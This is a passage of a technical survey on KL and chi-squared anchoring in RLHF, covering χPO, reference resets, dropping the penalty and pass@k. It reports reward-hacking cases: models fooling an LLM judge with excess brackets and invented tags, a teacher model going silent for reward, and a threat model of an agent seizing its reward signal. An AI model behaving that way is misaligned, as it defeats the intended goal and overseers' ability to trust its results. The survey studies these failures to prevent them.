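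For any policy π° the developer might want to match, χPO with the right β falls short of it by at most order √(C log N/n), where n is the number of comparisons, N is the number of candidate policies and C = 1 + χ²(π°‖π_ref). The only coverage this bound depends on is how well π_ref covers π°, whereas similar bounds for DPO depend on the worst-covered policy that training might choose. In the earlier extended example, where no β works well for DPO, DPO's shortfall falls no faster than 1/log n, so squaring the number of comparisons at best halves it.

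These results assume that human choices follow the Bradley–Terry model, that the candidates include the regularized optimum, and that differences in the implied reward are bounded. The bound also contains a factor that grows exponentially with the range of the rewards. The best β depends on C, which the developer doesn't know. Setting β in proportion to 1/√n doesn't require knowing C, but the bound then grows with C instead of √C.

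The experiments used the TL;DR summarization task, with three random seeds per setting. The table gives win rates.

| β | Passes through the data | χPO | DPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 1 | 56.5% | 55.8% |
| 0.05 | 2 | 56.1% | 50.3% |
| 0.05 | 4 | 48.0% | 38.0% |
| 0.005 | 1 | 50.6% | 14.7% |
| 0.005 | 2 | 52.8% | 3.4% |
| 0.005 | 4 | 51.6% | 0.5% |

At the usual setting of β = 0.05 and one pass, the difference is within the margin of error. But χPO fails much less badly when the anchor is too weak or training lasts too long. That helps a developer who cannot measure true quality and so cannot tell when to stop.

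### Proxies that correlate with the true reward

A proxy may be wrong for reasons that more data would not fix. In *Correlated Proxies*, Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan (2024) assume only that the proxy and true rewards have a positive correlation, r, on the base's behaviour. They define reward hacking as optimising such a proxy and ending up with less true reward than the base.

Measure each reward in units of its standard deviation under the base. For any policy that does only things the base might do, they prove that

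true gain ≥ ( proxy gain − √((1 − r²) χ²(π‖π_ref)) ) / r,

where both gains are relative to the base. To see why, write the proxy as r times the true reward plus √(1 − r²) times a noise term that is uncorrelated with the true reward under the base. Moving away from the base can raise the average noise by at most √χ², again by Cauchy–Schwarz.

If r = 0.8, a policy with a chi-squared divergence of 1 and a proxy gain of 0.9 has a true gain of at least 0.375. The largest possible proxy gain at that divergence is 1. The bound is positive only if the policy achieves more than a certain share of the largest proxy gain possible at its divergence, which is 60% for r = 0.8 and 87% for r = 0.5. The bound is zero for the base, so a policy that maximises it cannot be worse than the base. However, it may not be any better, and the developer has to estimate r without seeing the true reward.

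A KL penalty offers no such guarantee. The reward could overrate the one-in-a-billion response by 1,000 standard deviations and barely affect the correlation, yet a policy can give that response 1% of the time with a KL divergence of 0.15 nats from the base.

Laidlaw and colleagues also tested both penalties on a language model, using a larger reward model as a stand-in for the true reward. The base model scored 16.37, and training without a penalty lowered the score to 9.16. Either penalty prevented this drop at its best weight. The KL penalty scored 16.81 and the chi-squared penalty 16.94, a difference smaller than the variation between runs with the KL penalty. The researchers chose these weights using the true reward, which a developer could not do.

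In tasks with many steps, the protection also depends on what the penalty compares. In a simulation of insulin treatment, a policy that gave slightly less insulin at each step stayed close to the base in its actions but pushed patients' glucose far outside the healthy range. Penalizing differences from the base's actions failed to improve on the base in that simulation. Penalizing differences in how often the policy reached each situation and took each action in it worked much better. The two kinds of penalty are equivalent for a chatbot that gives a single response, but they can differ for a model that uses tools or holds long conversations.

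### The price of a stricter divergence

A chi-squared penalty holds back rare responses whether they are good or bad, so it preserves more of the base's flaws than a KL penalty does. In the earlier example, the base gives a good answer 10% of the time. If the reward is correct and β = 0.1, the regularized optimum gives flawed answers 0.04% of the time under a KL penalty and 28% of the time under χPO's combined penalty.

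A given β anchors the model more strongly in χPO than with the KL penalty, so a developer could lower it. Reducing flawed answers to 0.1% takes a β of about 0.11 with the KL penalty and 0.05 with χPO's combined penalty. The gap is far wider when good answers are rare. Raising a good answer from one in a million to 50% takes a β of 0.072 with the KL penalty but about 0.000002 with the combined one. At a β that low, the anchor provides almost no protection on prompts where the base's answers are more varied.

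The penalty depends only on probabilities, so it cannot distinguish a rare improvement from a rare error. A developer who expects the base to need large corrections must either accept more risk from a wrong reward or find another way to make good responses more common.

### A base that imitates people

Even a strict limit on divergence is only as safe as the base. *RL, but don't do anything I wouldn't do* (Cohen, Bengio and colleagues, 2024) considers a base that has learned to imitate trustworthy people. A trained model can stay close to this base and still be far from the people. Suppose the people never take some harmful action, while the base and the trained model each take it 1% of the time. The trained model's divergence from the base is zero, and the people's divergence from the base is 0.01 nats, but the trained model's divergence from the people is infinite.

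The problem is worst in unfamiliar situations. A careful imitator that has never seen how people act in a situation should rule out little and give simple behaviour a meaningful probability. Reinforcement learning can then amplify whichever simple behaviour earns the most reward.

Cohen and colleagues prove this for an idealised Bayesian imitator that considers every computable pattern and favours those with short programs. For any pattern that fits the past, another fits equally well but switches to maximising reward after some event that has never happened before. If describing the switch takes k extra bits, the imitator gives the switching pattern at least 2^(−k) times the weight of the original. A policy that makes the switch therefore diverges from the imitator by at most about 0.69k nats over its whole lifetime, even if the people being imitated would never behave that way. More training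 data helps only by making the simplest new event harder to describe, and that difficulty grows extremely slowly.

To conclude that this is dangerous, we must also assume that nearly maximal reward is harmful, for example because the surest way to get it is to take control of the reward signal. We must also assume that the agent is capable enough to find such a strategy and that it encounters a simple new event. Real language models are not ideal Bayesian imitators, and Cohen and colleagues say that current systems are too weak to show the predicted failure in full.

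They did find a milder version in an experiment with Mixtral, an open language model. The model played a teacher and earned reward when a simulated student's replies sounded positive. A hard limit kept the whole conversation within 10 or 20 nats of the base. With 20 nats, the teacher learned to say nothing, since an empty reply from the student counted as neutral and earned half the maximum reward. It used much of the 20 nats at the start, and staying silent after that added little to the total. GPT-3.5 judged the base's conversations better than the 20-nat teacher's 89% of the time and better than the 10-nat teacher's 85% of the time.

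A policy within 10 nats of the base can do every time what the base does only once in 22,000 responses. Cohen and colleagues think it implausible that one in 22,000 real conversations contains such a silent teacher, so the base probably overestimated how often people act this way. The experiment supports the claim that training can exploit simple behaviour while staying close to the base, but silence is far from catastrophic.

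Their proposed remedy is a more pessimistic imitator, which gives each action the lowest probability that any plausible model of the people assigns to it. These probabilities can add up to less than one, and the agent asks a person for help the rest of the time. If the true model of the people is among the plausible ones, an agent that stays within a given divergence of this imitator also stays within the same divergence of the people. Nobody knows how to compute such an imitator for a large language model, and staying close to one could prevent useful behaviour that no person has shown.

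### Correcting the reward instead

Wang and colleagues object to relying on the anchor at all, because a model trained under a tighter KL limit still maximises the wrong reward. They prefer to correct the reward and call the KL penalty a "last-resort hedge".

One way is to train against the worst reward that is still plausible, an approach known as distributionally robust optimization. Hahami, Zimmermann and colleagues (2026), in *A Unifying Lens on Reward Uncertainty in RLHF*, replace a single score with a distribution of possible scores and derive the pessimistic reward

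−β log E[exp(−r/β)].

If four of five equally trusted reward models give a response 1 and the fifth gives it 0, the average is 0.8. The pessimistic reward is 0.70 at β = 1 and 0.16 at β = 0.1, so it falls further below the average when the anchor is weaker. This helps only if the models' scores differ, and reward models built from the same base may share an error.

The anchor can remain even when the reward is corrected. In *Robust Optimization for Mitigating Reward Hacking with Correlated Proxies*, Liu, Sun and Zheng (2026) optimise for the worst case among all rewards that have a given correlation with the proxy under the base. Their solution still contains a chi-squared penalty, in a slightly tighter form than in Laidlaw and colleagues' earlier method. In five test environments, the new method had better worst-case results than the earlier one.

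Worst-case training can also be too cautious. Wang and colleagues therefore minimise the worst-case regret, the gap between the policy's reward and the best reward possible under the same altered scores. Suppose three responses score 1, 0.8 and 0.1, and the scores could be wrong by up to 1 point in total. Minimising worst-case regret gives them probabilities of 60%, 40% and 0%. Standard worst-case training gives 50%, 50% and 0%, ignoring which of the top two scored higher.

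In an experiment with a small Qwen model, the regret method raised the score from a separate, stronger reward model by up to 1.43, compared with 1.27 for ordinary GRPO, 1.20 for PPO and 0.79 for standard worst-case training. None of these runs had an explicit KL penalty, so the experiment does not show that the method beats an anchor. *Gradient Regularization Mitigates Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* compared a KL penalty with a 2026 method that penalises large gradients during training. The gradient method protected better when the reward model was weak.

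The objection is right that an anchor cannot repair a reward, but developers often have only an imperfect one. Even the regret method needs outside information about how wrong the reward might be. Wang and colleagues set its initial caution by comparing the proxy with the stronger reward model. They then increased that caution as the policy's KL divergence from the base grew, so their alternative to the anchor still uses distance from the base to judge how far to trust the reward.

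## When is it better to weaken, move or drop the anchor?

A weaker anchor, or none, works best when the reward is reliable and the base needs large changes. Moving the anchor suits long training runs, in which the model eventually becomes a better reference than the base. Replacing the base helps if the new one gives good responses more often. None of these choices reliably stops a model from narrowing to a few ways of solving problems.

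### Weakening the anchor

The right anchor strength, β, depends on how wrong the base is and how far the developer can trust the reward. If β is fixed, the developer has to rely on one guess about both for the whole run. DPO works this way, as Lambert points out, because the developer sets β before training and it stays constant.

A schedule lowers β during the run. This makes sense if the reward model also improves, for instance because raters keep supplying new comparisons. If the reward model stays the same, so do its errors, and a schedule that ends at β = 0.05 has the same regularized optimum as a run that used 0.05 throughout.

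An adaptive β, like the one Ziegler and colleagues used, holds the divergence near a target. The developer then chooses that target instead of β, but still needs to know the base to choose well. If the base gives the best answer 10% of the time, a model that always gives it needs a divergence of only 2.3 nats, so a target of 5 nats leaves plenty of room to exploit reward errors. If the base gives the best answer once in a million samples, the trained model can give it in only about 41% of responses under the same target.

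The James–Stein formula avoids this problem by calculating the anchor's weight from the observed distance between the data and the anchor. This method is hard to transfer to reward training. A policy may move far from its base because the base was wrong or because the policy is exploiting an error in the reward model, and it is impossible to tell which from the divergence alone.

### Moving the anchor

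A reference reset replaces π_ref during training with a more recent version of the model. Mingjie Liu and colleagues used resets in ProRL, a 2025 method for long reinforcement learning runs. *Scaling Up RL* (2025), which describes a similar method, explains that the KL term can come to dominate the loss as training goes on, so the updates shrink. The method therefore resets the reference from time to time and restarts the optimizer.

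Suppose that each round of training reaches its regularized optimum, which then becomes the reference for the next round. After k rounds,

π_k ∝ π_(k−1) exp(r/β) ∝ π_ref exp(kr/β),

where π_ref is the original base. This is the regularized optimum of a single run at β/k. If the base gives a good answer 10% of the time and β = 0.5, successive rounds raise the share of good answers to 45%, 86%, 98%, 99.7% and 99.96%. The last figure matches one run at β = 0.1. Each round looks strongly anchored, but the original base counts for less and less. Errors in the reward also accumulate, because every round applies them again.

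Johannes Ackermann and colleagues tested this equivalence in *Gradient Regularization Mitigates Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*. They trained models to summarise Reddit posts, used an 8-billion-parameter reward model as the gold standard, and usually reset the reference model every 200 steps. The table shows how often the gold-standard model scored the trained model's summary higher than a reference summary.

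| Model | Before reinforcement learning | Fixed reference | With resets |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia 1B | 17.8% | 62.2% | 78.1% |
| Pythia 2.8B | 25.6% | 68.5% | 76.4% |
| Qwen 2.5 0.5B | 16.4% | 54.1% | 70.2% |
| Qwen 2.5 1.5B | 28.1% | 82.5% | 82.0% |

An experiment on Pythia 1B compared a single run at β = 0.06 with reference resets at β = 0.3, which should match it after five rounds. The proxy rewards were similar by step 1,200, but the gold reward was much higher with resets. No fixed β closed the gap. A schedule that kept the original reference and divided β by the round number did better than a fixed β but still fell short of resets, even though it has the same ideal optimum in every round.

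Ackermann and colleagues conclude that resets change the path of training. They argue that reward hacking often exploits sharp peaks, where a small change in the model's parameters makes the proxy reward drop. In each round, the gradient jumped after the reset, the reward rose and levelled off, and then the gradient shrank. As it shrank, the peak became flatter and the reward model became more accurate on the policy's own responses. The next round therefore started where the reward was more trustworthy. Longer rounds gave better results, as one would expect from this explanation, but took more computation.

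Ackermann and colleagues' supporting proof assumes continuous, normally distributed actions and a true reward that changes smoothly, and neither assumption fits text well. They acknowledge that a flat peak in the reward model can still be wrong. The gains did not carry over to AlpacaFarm, a dataset of general instructions. There, models with 0.5, 1.5 and 3 billion parameters won 17.4%, 27.1% and 49.2% of comparisons when trained with resets, and 16.9%, 27.6% and 52.8% with an ordinary KL penalty. Those runs used early stopping, which may have left resets little time to help. In the summarisation task, resets changed DPO's win rates by less than two percentage points. Ackermann and colleagues suggest that DPO benefits less because it has no separate reward model with sharp peaks to avoid.

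Resetting the anchor to the best model so far does not solve the problem either. In *ARMOR*, Huang, Wu and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B on mathematics problems without a KL penalty until its accuracy on the AIME 2024 competition problems peaked. They then made that checkpoint the reference and continued training with different penalty strengths (β). At β = 0.001, 0.01 and 0.1, accuracy still fell after a delay. At β = 1, it stayed stable but stopped improving. When they anchored the model to its original base instead, accuracy fell quickly.

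The reward in these runs came from an automatic check of the answer, and it rose on the training problems even as accuracy on new problems fell. Huang and colleagues attribute the decline to shortcuts that work on the training problems but do not generalise. The reverse KL penalty does little to prevent this, since a policy can drop many of the reference's solutions while increasing the reverse KL only slightly. In their measurements, raising β cut the reverse KL sharply but the forward KL much less, so the model was still dropping solutions that the reference used.

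Their alternative adds one correct answer from the reference to every group of training samples. It also changes the limit on each update. PPO and similar algorithms stop raising a token's probability once it reaches 1 + ε times its old value. ARMOR applies this limit to a mixture that gives the policy weight α and the reference weight 1 − α, so the ceiling becomes

(1 + ε)π_old + ε((1 − α)/α)π_ref.

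With ε = 0.2 and α = 0.5, a token with a probability of 1% under the old policy and 10% under the reference can rise to 3.2% in one update, instead of 1.2%, so training can recover good solutions more quickly. With both changes, accuracy on new problems kept improving after the baseline's had begun to decline.

A moving anchor is also useful when the goal changes during training. *Efficient Multilingual Reasoning Transfer via Progressive Code-Switching* (2026) teaches a model to reason in another language by gradually raising the share of its reasoning that must be in that language. Late in training, when this share is large, the method resets the reference and applies a KL penalty. Removing both lowered performance substantially, but the comparison does not separate their effects.

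### Replacing the reference

A developer can also choose a different reference from the start. Cha and Cho (2025), in *Why Alignment Must Precede Distillation*, study the common case where the reference is a distilled model, a small model trained to imitate a larger one. Distillation tends to lose rare responses, so they recommend preference-training the larger model first and distilling it afterwards.

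The first experiment used artificial data in eight clusters. The larger reference model covered six clusters and the distilled one covered three or four. The reward favoured a single cluster. Before any reward training, the larger model produced more than twice as many samples with near-maximum reward as the three-cluster model. Across 20 runs per setting with PPO, GRPO and DPO, preference training before distillation gave higher and more consistent rewards than the reverse order. Models that started from the distilled reference did not recover with more training steps.

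The same order worked better with SmolLM2 language models, in tests with both PPO and DPO and three random seeds. However, preference training in that order used a model with 360 million parameters, compared with 135 million in the other order, so the larger model's extra capacity may explain part of the difference.

Every comparison has the same weight when DPO training starts, because the model starts as a copy of the reference. Cha and Cho therefore overstate the problem when they also argue that DPO gives almost no training signal if the reference assigns the preferred response a very low probability. The signal fades only as the model changes. If the preferred response starts out a million times less likely than the rejected one, then by the time the two are equally likely, the weight has fallen to 40% of its initial value at β = 0.1, but to 0.2% at β = 0.5. A poor reference therefore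 matters much more when the anchor is stronger (higher β).

Several references can share the work. *Theoretical Analysis of KL-regularized RLHF with Multiple Reference Models* (2025) considers a penalty that is a weighted average of the divergences from K references, with weights α₁, …, α_K that add up to one. The regularized optimum is

π*(y|x) ∝ π₁(y|x)^α₁ ⋯ π_K(y|x)^α_K exp(r(x,y)/β).

The references act as one anchor whose log-probabilities are a weighted average of theirs. If two equally weighted references show a flaw in 50% and 1% of responses, the combined anchor shows it in 9%. If both show a flaw equally often, the combined anchor shows it just as often, in the same way that a bias common to every source remains in shrinkage estimation.

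This kind of averaging also suppresses skills that only one reference has. If one reference gives a good response 1% of the time and the other gives it once in a million samples, the combined anchor, with equal weights, gives it only 0.01% of the time. A forward KL penalty averages the probabilities themselves, so its combined anchor would give that response 0.5% of the time. Either way, the developer has to choose the weights, and the best choice depends on what each reference gets wrong.

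### Dropping the anchor

In March 2025, two open projects trained Qwen2.5-32B to reason without a KL penalty. One of them, *DAPO* (2025), from ByteDance and Tsinghua University, argues that the penalty is unnecessary because a model learning to write long chains of reasoning can end up far from its base. The DAPO model scored 50% on AIME 2024, compared with 47% for DeepSeek's model from the same base, which took twice as many training steps. The DAPO team started from a score of 30% and measured how much each of several other changes contributed, but did not test removing the penalty separately.

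Hu, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Open-Reasoner-Zero*, trained a 7-billion-parameter model with the anchoring penalty in the reward, in the loss, or in neither. The run without a penalty had the highest average score on three benchmarks, and both forms of penalty slowed training. Their 32-billion-parameter model, also trained without a penalty, scored 48.1% on AIME 2024 with a tenth of DeepSeek's training steps.

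*Scaling Up RL* suggests that dropping the penalty mainly suits pretrained models that have not yet had supervised fine-tuning. The main Open-Reasoner-Zero runs fit that description. But Hu and colleagues also trained a fine-tuned Llama 3.1 model, and it too did best without a KL term in the loss. So the stage of training does not fully explain when dropping the penalty helps.

Both projects had reliable rewards and plenty of data (about 17,000 problems for DAPO and 129,000 for Open-Reasoner-Zero), and either of these conditions could reduce the need for an anchor. Hu and colleagues found that training on a standard set of 7,500 problems plateaued early, while larger sets kept improving results. They varied the data and the penalty in separate experiments, so their results do not show whether a penalty would have helped more with fewer problems.

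Ackermann and colleagues provide more direct evidence by changing the reward while keeping the problems the same. They trained two Qwen 2.5 models on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems. In one version, a program checked the answer, and in the other, a language model with 1.5 billion parameters judged it after being given the correct answer. The table gives accuracy on new problems.

| Training | Program, 0.5B model | Program, 1.5B model | Judge, 0.5B model | Judge, 1.5B model |
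|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 3.0% | 37.5% | 3.0% | 37.5% |
| No penalty | 52.1% | 72.9% | 20.7% | 1.9% |
| KL penalty | 44.2% | 72.4% | 24.2% | 55.5% |
| Gradient penalty | 56.2% | 75.7% | 41.0% | 67.8% |

When the program supplied the reward, the KL penalty lowered the smaller model's accuracy by eight points and made little difference to the larger model. When the judge supplied the reward and there was no penalty, the larger model ended far below its starting accuracy. In such runs, the models learned to fool the judge by adding excessive brackets and invented formatting tags. Both versions used the same amount of data, so the difference came from the reliability of the reward. The size of the effect is less certain, because the researchers did not tune β for this task and ran the larger model only once per setting.

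A model can still overfit to the training problems when the reward is reliable, as the ARMOR experiments show. In another experiment, Ackermann and colleagues trained a 1.5-billion-parameter model on harder mathematics, with no penalty and with a program checking the answers. On the kinds of problem where the base scored below 20%, average accuracy rose from 11.7% to 15.2% in the first 250 steps, then fell to 14.3% by step 1,000. On the easiest problems, accuracy kept rising slightly. A larger and more varied set of problems or an anchor could reduce the risk of overfitting, but this experiment tested neither.

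Ackermann and colleagues say that by 2026 developers had generally dropped the penalty for tasks with checkable answers, and they give the GLM-4.5 and Olmo models as examples. *UloRL* (2025), a method for training on very long answers, followed DAPO in leaving it out. The Kimi team kept it for stability. Other developers keep a penalty so weak that it hardly limits the optimum. Huang and colleagues note that DeepSeek-R1, for example, used β = 0.001.

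DAPO has no KL term, so nothing pulls the model back to its original base, but it keeps PPO's limit on each update. The usual limit of 20% lets a rare token gain only a little probability but does not effectively cap a token already at 90%. The DAPO team found that this asymmetry reduced the variety of the model's outputs, so they raised the upper limit to 28%.

### Can training go beyond the base's abilities?

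Researchers disagree about whether reinforcement learning on checkable tasks teaches new abilities or only makes the base model's best answers more frequent. They often measure this with pass@k, the probability that at least one of k sampled answers is correct. According to *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (2026), Yue and colleagues found in 2025 that standard training often raised pass@1 but left pass@k at large k no higher than the base's, and sometimes lower.

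Training can raise pass@1 while lowering pass@64. Suppose a base model solves each problem on 30% of attempts, so its pass@1 is 30% and its pass@64 is almost 100%. If the trained model always solves 60% of the problems and never solves the rest, both figures become 60%. The trained model succeeds twice as often on a single attempt, but it can no longer solve 40% of the problems.

*What Does an LLM Learn from Reinforcement Learning?* (2026) examined 29 GSM8K problems that Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B got wrong before training, when it always chose its most likely next token, and right afterwards. When the base model instead sampled 64 answers to each problem, it got 23.5% of them right on average and solved every problem at least once. In this case, training only had to make existing solutions more likely.

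*Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning-Based LLM Reasoning* (2026) cites a proof by Davis and Recht that the common training algorithms make no progress if the base cannot produce any correct answer. If all sampled answers to a problem earn the same reward, training does not favor any of them. If the base has a one in 10,000 chance of solving a problem, only about one in 157 groups of 64 samples will contain a correct answer.

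The ProRL team, by contrast, argues that longer training can expand what a model can solve. In *What Does an LLM Learn from Reinforcement Learning?*, most of the early gain came from learning the required answer format. But when the researchers trained for another 2,000 steps after an apparent plateau, accuracy rose from 30.0% to 40.8%, even under a scoring rule that ignored format errors. This was a real gain in reasoning, although higher average accuracy does not show that the base model could never have found the new solutions.

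*Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* accepts that a problem with no correct samples teaches nothing directly, and proposes training on an ordered sequence of tasks to extend what the model can solve. The same parameters produce every answer, so success on easier problems can make a correct answer to a harder one more likely. Davis and Recht's condition rules out progress when the model succeeds on no problems at all, but it doesn't rule out this approach. Open-Reasoner-Zero used a related idea near the end of training, with 100 extra steps on about 13,000 problems that its model had solved fewer than 4 times in 64 attempts.

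Pass@k cannot fully settle the question. If a base model fails 64 times in a row, its true success rate could still be as high as 4.6% at 95% confidence. When k is large, a problem can also count as solved because of a lucky guess or a faulty argument that happens to end in the right number. Results for a model with 1.5 billion parameters, trained briefly on school mathematics, do not establish a limit for larger models with far more training.

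The KL penalty matters less to this dispute than it may seem. With β as low as DeepSeek-R1's, the optimal policy under the penalty can give high probability to almost any response. The practical limit is that training can reinforce a correct answer only after the model has sampled one. A better base or easier intermediate problems can remove that limit, but dropping the anchor does not.

### What a model can lose without an anchor

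The most obvious risk is forgetting, in which a model loses earlier skills as it learns new ones. *A Quantitative Characterization of Forgetting in Post-Training* (Balasubramanian and Kasiviswanathan, 2026) analyses a model that divides its output between an old behaviour, with share w, and a new one. When the two behaviours do not overlap, supervised fine-tuning on only new examples adds log(1/(1 − w)) to the loss. This term is smallest at w = 0, so the model gives up the old behaviour completely even if it can represent both perfectly. Mixing a fraction λ of old examples into the data moves the minimum of the loss to w = λ.

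Reinforcement learning does better in their analysis if its target gives the old behaviour a share α. The loss then contains

w log(w/α) + (1 − w) log((1 − w)/(1 − α)),

which is smallest at w = α. This result depends on a target that includes the old behaviour, which is what an anchor to the base supplies. Pure reward maximisation has no such target. In line with this, Balasubramanian and Kasiviswanathan find that a reward-seeking method called TTT-Discover can lose the old behaviour when its KL anchor is too weak.

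Even without a penalty, training on the model's own samples may limit forgetting. Idan Shenfeld, Jyothish Pari and Pulkit Agrawal argue in *RL's Razor* (2025) that this on-policy training causes less forgetting than supervised fine-tuning. One reason is that it reinforces answers the model already gives. If a base solves a problem 10% of the time, the nearest policy that always solves it is 2.3 nats away, whereas imitating an outside expert whose solution the base would give once in a million samples moves the model 13.8 nats. On-policy training does not always find the nearest policy, but it starts with solutions close to the base.

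Open-Reasoner-Zero offers some evidence that a model can keep its general knowledge without a penalty for moving away from its base. After reinforcement learning on mathematics and reasoning, the 32-billion-parameter model scored 84.9% on MMLU, a broad test of knowledge, compared with 83.3% for its base. On the harder MMLU-Pro, it rose from 55.1% to 74.4%. Both tests reward reasoning as well as knowledge, so better reasoning could hide some forgetting. They also don't measure skills such as writing style and safe behaviour.

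Loss of variety is a more persistent problem. *Binary Rewards and Reinforcement Learning* points out that with right-or-wrong rewards, even a very weak KL penalty should in theory preserve all the base model's ways of reaching correct answers.

Real training can miss this target. Huang, Xu and Li (2026), in *All Work and No Play Makes Jack a Dull Boy*, trained Qwen and Phi models with three common algorithms and two penalised versions of GRPO, one with a KL penalty. In all five cases, accuracy on competition mathematics eventually dropped abruptly. Before the drop, the models had begun to use fewer distinct solution methods, and prompting could no longer reliably bring back the others.

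Huang, Xu and Li prove that a fixed KL penalty cannot always prevent this narrowing. Their proof gives each strategy a single reward and shows that the best strategy dominates when its advantage is large compared with β. This simplification understates the anchor's effect. Suppose that β = 0.01 and a base uses two strategies equally often, one correct 80% of the time and the other 60%. If each strategy's reward is its success rate, the regularized optimum uses the better one almost exclusively. If each answer is instead rewarded for its own correctness, the optimum uses the strategies 57% and 43% of the time. The collapse in their experiments therefore probably comes more from how training reaches its solution than from the penalised objective.

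Their remedy uses another language model to suggest several methods for each training problem. The model being trained practises all of them, and an extra term in the loss keeps any one method from dominating. This improved scores by up to 13.4 percentage points for Qwen and 11.5 for Phi over strong baselines, including penalised ones. Like ARMOR, it preserves variety by making the model practise solutions it might otherwise abandon, which a penalty on distance from the base does not do.
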